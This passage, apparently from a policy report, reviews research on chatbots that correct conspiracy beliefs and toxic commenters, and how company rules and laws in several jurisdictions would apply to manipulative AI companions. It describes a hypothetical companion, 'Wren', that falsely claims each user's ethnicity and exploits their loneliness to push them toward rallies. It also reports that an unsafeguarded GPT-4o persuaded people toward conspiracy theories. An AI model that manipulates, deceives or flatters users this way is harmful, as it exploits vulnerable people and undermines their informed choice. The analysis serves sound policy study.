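Conspiracy theories that people share with their friends are the most relevant to group identity. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them agreed with the theory, and found no reliable sign that such agreement made the belief harder to change. But among the quarter of participants with the most agreement from people close to them, the conversation lowered belief by 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, against about 13 points for participants overall. The gap could be due to chance, or it could mean that people find it harder to change their minds when that means disagreeing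 with their friends. The participants were paid volunteers, who may be more open to correction than committed members of a movement.

### Corrections after political attacks

A chatbot has fewer facts to offer in the days after an attack, when rumors about the culprits spread fastest. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with people who believed conspiracy theories about two recent attacks. The first experiment, with 472 people, ran 3–11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 people, ran 6–8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

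Talking to the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts did. When little was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking people what evidence would change their minds. The result is encouraging because a new grievance may also concern events the chatbot knows little about.

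The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on support for political violence, which was already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Correcting an opinion is different from preventing violence, as McCauley and Moskalenko's two pyramids would suggest.

Lasting effects on other beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the AI about it were less likely to believe that someone was hiding the truth about a second attempt. But people who had discussed Kirk's killing were no less suspicious than others about a later attack on a church in Michigan. They scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

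### The trial with users who posted toxic comments

Chatbot conversations have had less success outside paid surveys. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with moderators of seven large Reddit forums to contact people whose comments the forums had removed and a program had rated as toxic, meaning rude or hostile enough to drive others away. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned some to a control group and invited the rest to talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

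In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Depending on the version, it then told stories, referred to the forum's rules or used no particular approach. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

For the second wave, the researchers had the chatbot open instead by asking what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had ever done something online that they weren't proud of. Hostility fell from 29% to 11% of conversations, and self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. However, only 9% of people accepted the gentler invitation, compared with 20% before, so some of the improvement may have come from recruiting more cooperative people.

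Neither approach measurably changed people's later behavior. Over four weeks, those who had talked to a chatbot were about as toxic as the control group, and moderators were about as likely to remove their comments. People who had seemed reflective improved no more than the others. One likely reason is that the people who were most toxic before the trial also tended to have the most hostile conversations, while many of the reflective people had little bad behavior to give up.

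The chatbots were old, and the typical conversation had only three messages from each side, so a longer program with a current model might do better. But better arguments may not be enough, because many participants already knew their comments were toxic. People who insult strangers when angry usually aren't missing a fact, as a conspiracy theorist may be.

The two lines of research are reasonably consistent. Facts seem to account for most of the change in people's beliefs, at least when they are paid to stay and listen. A gentle opening may matter more when they are free to leave. A chatbot talking to a user with a grievance probably needs both, and even then a change of mind during the conversation may not last past the next argument.

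### When benevolent steering is manipulation

Helping a user leave an extremist group means changing whom they count as "us", which recruiters also try to do. A good purpose isn't enough to distinguish the two, since most recruiters believe in their cause. It matters more whether the user knows what the chatbot is trying to do and has a fair chance to refuse.

Being open about trying to change users' minds seems to make a chatbot little or no less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, its effect on their beliefs did not detectably weaken. Companies therefore have little excuse for correcting users in secret. If a hidden fusion score changed how a chatbot treated a user, that would be manipulative even if every reply was kind, because the user couldn't object to a judgment they didn't know about.

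Accuracy matters too, because the same technique can mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard version was about as effective in both directions. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points and left the reduction almost unchanged. Mostly accurate claims could still mislead people a little, presumably because the AI chose which ones to mention.

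An instruction to be truthful is less useful when a chatbot is trying to change someone's identity. A user can check whether immigrants commit most crimes, but "Immigrants are part of us", the message of the common-identity chatbot in Jeboda's experiment, is partly an invitation to see people differently. A chatbot can make that case openly to someone who wants to discuss immigration. Adding it to help with a tax return would be manipulation, however good the cause, and a company with the opposite politics could use the same method.

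Some ways of weakening fusion are objectionable in themselves. Wright and colleagues list imprisonment, cutting people off from social support and sowing distrust of their group, and note that such methods can backfire. A chatbot could do a mild version by hinting that a user's friends in the movement don't really care about him. Unless it had good evidence, it would be lying to a vulnerable person and perhaps leaving him with only the chatbot to talk to. If it suggested he call his brother or rejoin his old football team, it would also be trying to change his loyalties, but he could see what it was suggesting and say no.

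One fair objection is that every reply influences the user, and that a chatbot which never challenges anyone leaves the persuading to extremists. Few people call it manipulation when doctors urge patients to stop smoking, but patients go to doctors for health advice. A user who asks for help leaving a movement has similarly invited the chatbot to push, unlike one who asks for help with a job application. A user who talks about killing people has a weaker claim to be left alone, because other people's lives are at stake. Even then, the chatbot can challenge him openly, refuse to help and urge him to contact someone.

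Companies can't determine whether a conversation was harmful just by asking users whether they liked it. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the AI as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it corrected one. Their trust in AI also rose more when it promoted the theory.

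## Company rules and law

Companies and governments have written rules against some kinds of manipulation by chatbots, but they don't seem to have had group identity in mind. The rules mostly deal with violence, elections, suicide and children.

A hypothetical AI companion called Wren, sold to lonely adults, shows what the rules cover. Wren remembers what users tell it and calls each user's ethnic or religious group "our people". After a few weeks, it starts warning users that their group is losing its place in the country and urging them to attend rallies. The rallies are legal and peaceful, and Wren admits to being an AI.

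### What the companies forbid

If Wren's owner built it on a large company's model, that company's rules would apply. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from using its models to "manipulate or deceive people" or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) instead lists several kinds of deception, such as impersonating someone. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what its own chatbot should not write, including calls to violence and statements that dehumanize protected groups.

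| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Bans manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | Bans manipulative techniques that impair decisions | Bans several kinds of deception |
| Emotional reliance | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Political persuasion | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans false claims, fake personas and hidden sponsors | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
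| Extremism | Bans use for terrorism or hate-based violence | Bans inciting or promoting violent extremism | Bans facilitating violent extremism |
| Claiming to belong to the user's group | No rule | No rule | No rule |

These policies mostly govern what customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish guidance on how their models should behave, including on emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec to advise against language that could encourage isolation or reliance on the assistant. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may give emotional support but should care whether the person has other sources of it. Both companies let operators give a model a persona, so it is uncertain how much of this guidance Wren would follow.

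Character.AI took the bluntest approach of any AI companion company to users' emotional reliance. In November 2025, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but the restriction did not cover adults.

OpenAI has the strictest rule on politics. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to draft a speech for a person to deliver, but not to run "public-facing chatbots" or choose which voters should get which message. However, OpenAI defines campaigning as mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Wren could urge people to attend a rally against immigration without meeting this definition, although the separate ban on lobbying might apply if the rally targeted a particular bill.

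Anthropic has the clearest rule against simulated crowds, though it doesn't ban campaigning in general. It forbids fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", as well as bots that claim to be human. The accounts the Zurich researchers ran on Reddit would break this rule.

Whether "our people" counts as deception is less clear. Wren's owner could argue that users know they are talking to an AI and that the shared ancestry is part of the fiction. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which would support this defense. But a user who knows that Wren is an AI may not know that it also says "our people" to members of a rival group, which seems more important to disclose.

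The rules on extremism would probably not affect Wren. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) argues that many safeguards look for famous names, slogans, weapons and open incitement, and so miss much of what extremists produce. Wren's talk of a group losing its place contains none of these markers.

Usage rules matter more at OpenAI now that it has stopped testing its models for mass manipulation before release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered this a critical risk and chose to rely on its usage rules and monitoring instead. Wren's owner could avoid all three companies' rules by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

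### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if a system meets every one of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
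3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Wren might meet the first condition by pretending to share every user's ancestry. It could plausibly meet the third too, since Hackenburg's petition experiments showed that a short conversation with AI can get people to act. But ordinary persuasion also changes decisions, so a regulator would have to show that Wren impaired users' judgment as well as influencing it.

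The last condition would usually protect Wren's owner, because attending a peaceful rally is a political right and it would be strange to call it a significant harm. The ban could apply if Wren led users to give away their savings. It could also apply if the rallies were likely to end in attacks on a minority, because harm to other people counts too. The owner wouldn't need to have intended the harm.

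A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The Act's introduction lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. It doesn't mention loneliness, though a regulator could argue that severe isolation is a social situation. This ban requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique.

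Dukić and colleagues explain that, outside these bans, the AI Act treats most chatbots as lower-risk products and mainly requires them to disclose that they are AI. They add that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, doesn't clearly cover private conversations with a standalone chatbot.

EU rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, are more relevant to how Wren chooses its message. Online political advertisers may target people using personal data only if those people supplied the data and explicitly agreed to this use. Even with consent, advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. Wren does this kind of profiling when it decides which "people" to claim as its own.

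But the message must first count as political advertising. Generally, it must come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law, usually for payment. If a party paid Wren's owner to promote its rallies, the rules would probably apply. If the owner simply believed in the cause, or had noticed that angry users renew their subscriptions, the rules might not apply. Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot's reply in a private conversation counts as an advertisement.

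### California and New York

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI. American states have meanwhile written their own laws on companion chatbots. The laws in California and New York give adults little protection from anything Wren does.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These requirements would not prevent Wren from sending every user to a rally.

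New York has similar rules for users of all ages. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must also refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

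Both states added much stricter laws for children in 2026. California's is called Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide, and it passed by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

California's *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively or suggesting that the child needs to return often. The chatbot also must not claim to understand the child because of "a special or unique relationship". This is the closest California comes to a rule about group identity, since a chatbot that says "I understand you because we're the same people"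 is arguably making such a claim. By default, the chatbot must not remember earlier conversations, and children may use it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day.

Operators have until July 2027 to comply with these duties. Adam's Law also deletes the 2025 law's protections for known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so there may be six months in 2027 when neither set of protections applies.

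The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) goes further. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lists 12 features that operators may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, suggest that it is human or has human emotions, or flatter the user. It may not express "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if the user asks for them. It also may not use personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

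Wren should therefore never tell a 15-year-old in New York that "our people" need him on Saturday. The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, so ChatGPT would have to comply too. Operators who don't check users' ages by an approved method must withhold the 12 features from everyone, which could protect some adults too.

### China and Britain

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, covering products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would bar companies from aiming to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. Companies would have to watch for emotional dependence, intervene when they found it, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. For adults, the draft comes much closer to addressing the problem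 with Wren than the American laws do.

The same draft bans content that damages national unity, promotes illegal religious activity or spreads rumors that disrupt society. Officials could use these terms to shut down a companion that spoke for Tibetan Buddhists and ignore one that spoke for Chinese nationalists. If Wren's rallies displeased the government, Wren would very likely be illegal under the draft, even if it treated its users honestly.

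Wren would probably fall outside Britain's main online safety law, the Online Safety Act 2023, which mainly covers services where users share content with one another. Dukić and colleagues explain that the Act's duties may extend to a chatbot built into such a service, but that standalone chatbots are often out of scope. The government declined to support amendments to create specific duties for chatbots, but as of July 2026 it was looking for a way to bring chatbots under the Act.

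### Which versions of Wren the rules would reach

Small changes to Wren make a large difference to which rules apply.

| Version of Wren | Rules most likely to reach it |
|---|---|
| Urges adults to attend a peaceful rally unconnected to an election | General company bans on manipulation; China's draft |
| Promotes a party's election rally | OpenAI's ban on campaigning; EU advertising rules if the party is behind it |
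| Talks to a 15-year-old | New York's law from January 2027; California's from July 2027 |
| Claims to be human | All three companies' rules on deception; EU, California and New York disclosure rules |
| Sends users to a rally likely to turn violent | All three companies' rules on violence; possibly the AI Act's bans |
| Adds 500 fake users who say they are going | Anthropic's ban on fake personas; OpenAI's ban on deceit |

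Company rules and laws are least likely to stop the original Wren, in the first row. That is partly right, because a free country shouldn't stop adults from hearing that they ought to attend a rally. But Wren is objectionable because it pretends to share every user's ancestry and uses their loneliness to make the appeal more effective. A general ban on manipulation might cover this, but a company would have to notice it and decide to act.

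### ISD's proposals

Dukić and colleagues at ISD want Britain to close the gap for standalone chatbots. They propose that Ofcom, the communications regulator, require developers to test models in long conversations in which a user grows more aggrieved, becomes more attached to a group and starts to think about acting. Developers would publish overall results, and independent researchers would have a legal right to audit high-risk systems.

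Long tests would catch models that start cautiously and end up agreeing with everything. But they might miss Wren, which raises group identity with people who only wanted company, because ISD's own test conversations began with a hostile question from the user. A better test for Wren would use friendly users with no grievance, from groups that dislike each other. Wren would fail if it told a Serb that "our people" were in danger from Croats and told a Croat the same about Serbs.

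ISD also wants stricter duties for AI companions, based on how a system works rather than how a company markets it. Regulators would identify companions by their emotional responsiveness, memory and repeated one-to-one use. This makes sense because Kirk and colleagues found that most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose chatbots. Higher-risk systems would need safeguards against uncritical agreement, closer monitoring, and ways to slow down escalating conversations.

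Dukić and colleagues point out that the user, the model's developer or the app store could each be liable when a chatbot contributes to violence. They argue that developers have little incentive to invest in safety until the law settles who is liable. They don't say how the law should divide the blame, which would be difficult in a case like Chail's, where the plan existed before the chatbot did.

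Their most useful proposal for Wren may be a duty to disclose what a deployed system is designed to do, including more openness about system prompts. An instruction to adopt each user's ethnicity would be hard to defend once a regulator had read it. The proposal would help less with a chatbot that drifted into the same behavior without instructions.

ISD suggests treating fringe systems more strictly than mainstream ones. Social media laws often define the riskiest services by size, and regulators would have to avoid doing that here. A threshold based on user numbers could exempt Gab's Arya, which gave three-quarters of the high-risk replies in ISD's tests.

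### Free expression

Wren's users have a right to hear political appeals, including ones that outsiders find alarming. ISD's analysts counted encouragement to political action as a type of harm and recorded it 51 times in Arya's high-risk replies. That classification is understandable in a conversation about stopping "white genocide", but a regulator who applied it without that context could penalize a chatbot for telling people to protest.

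ISD limits its concern to extremism, which it defines as advocating the dominance of one identity group over another. A rally for equal treatment would not meet this definition, but nonviolent advocacy of dominance would. Regulators would still have to judge political ideas, and in many countries they would judge their opponents' ideas most harshly.

American courts have not settled whether the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that Character.AI's output was speech. New York's ban on personal opinions looks especially open to challenge, because it restricts what a chatbot can express even when a 17-year-old asks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that California's separate law on teenagers' social media would cut them off from "essential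 information and experiences" (quoted by Lecher). Strict chatbot laws could face a similar complaint. One reply is that New York still lets chatbots explain an issue if they don't present the explanation as their own feelings.

### Religious and political chatbots

A church might offer a chatbot that says "we believe" and invites people to a service, and a union might offer one that tells members when "our" march begins. Both use group language to mobilize people, but the user has chosen the group and knows who is speaking. OpenAI's rules would stop a political party from running an equally honest chatbot to talk to voters. The company says it wants to give society more time to adapt. That is reasonable for one company, since the party can use another provider, but the same ban from a government would be worrying.

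Rules against deception work better for these cases than rules against group language. Anthropic's policy would allow a labelled church chatbot but forbid a network of invented worshippers. The EU's advertising rules make an exception for parties and associations that write to their own members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

ISD's approach would be harder on the church, because a chatbot that remembers a parishioner's bereavement and asks about it every evening has all the features that the approach would treat as higher-risk. The chatbot might deserve extra testing, since grieving people are easy to exploit, but a small congregation could struggle to pay for an audit.

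### Vague definitions and private conversations

Companies can't easily obey vague rules. California bans praise that is "disproportionate to the context", and New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without specifying how much praise is allowed. New York allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If each flattering reply counted separately, a chatbot that overpraised 1,000 teenagers once each could cost its owner $25 million. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold to everyone.

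Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples. New York's attorney general can issue detailed rules, and ISD wants Ofcom to write codes of practice. But the attorney general can also add any other feature that "simulates companionship" to the list, so companies could face changing rules. The AI Act's threshold of significant harm is also vague, but because it is high, regulators are less likely to punish a harmless product.

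Enforcing rules about private conversations may require someone to read those conversations. OpenAI already uses automated systems to analyze users' content and behavior for signs of rule violations. A legal duty to look for radicalization would extend such monitoring to people's religion and politics, and detection errors would mostly affect harmless users.

Dukić and colleagues propose reviewing samples of conversations with users' identities removed or protected, and allowing or requiring companies to contact the authorities only about credible and imminent threats of serious harm. Doctors and privacy experts would help set the threshold. These limits are sensible but answer only part of the objection. Months of personal conversations with an AI companion can identify someone even without a name, and a company can't report an imminent threat without finding out who made it.

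Testing the product before release avoids most of this problem, because testers can play the part of users. A regulator could learn that Wren says "our people" to everyone without reading real users' conversations.
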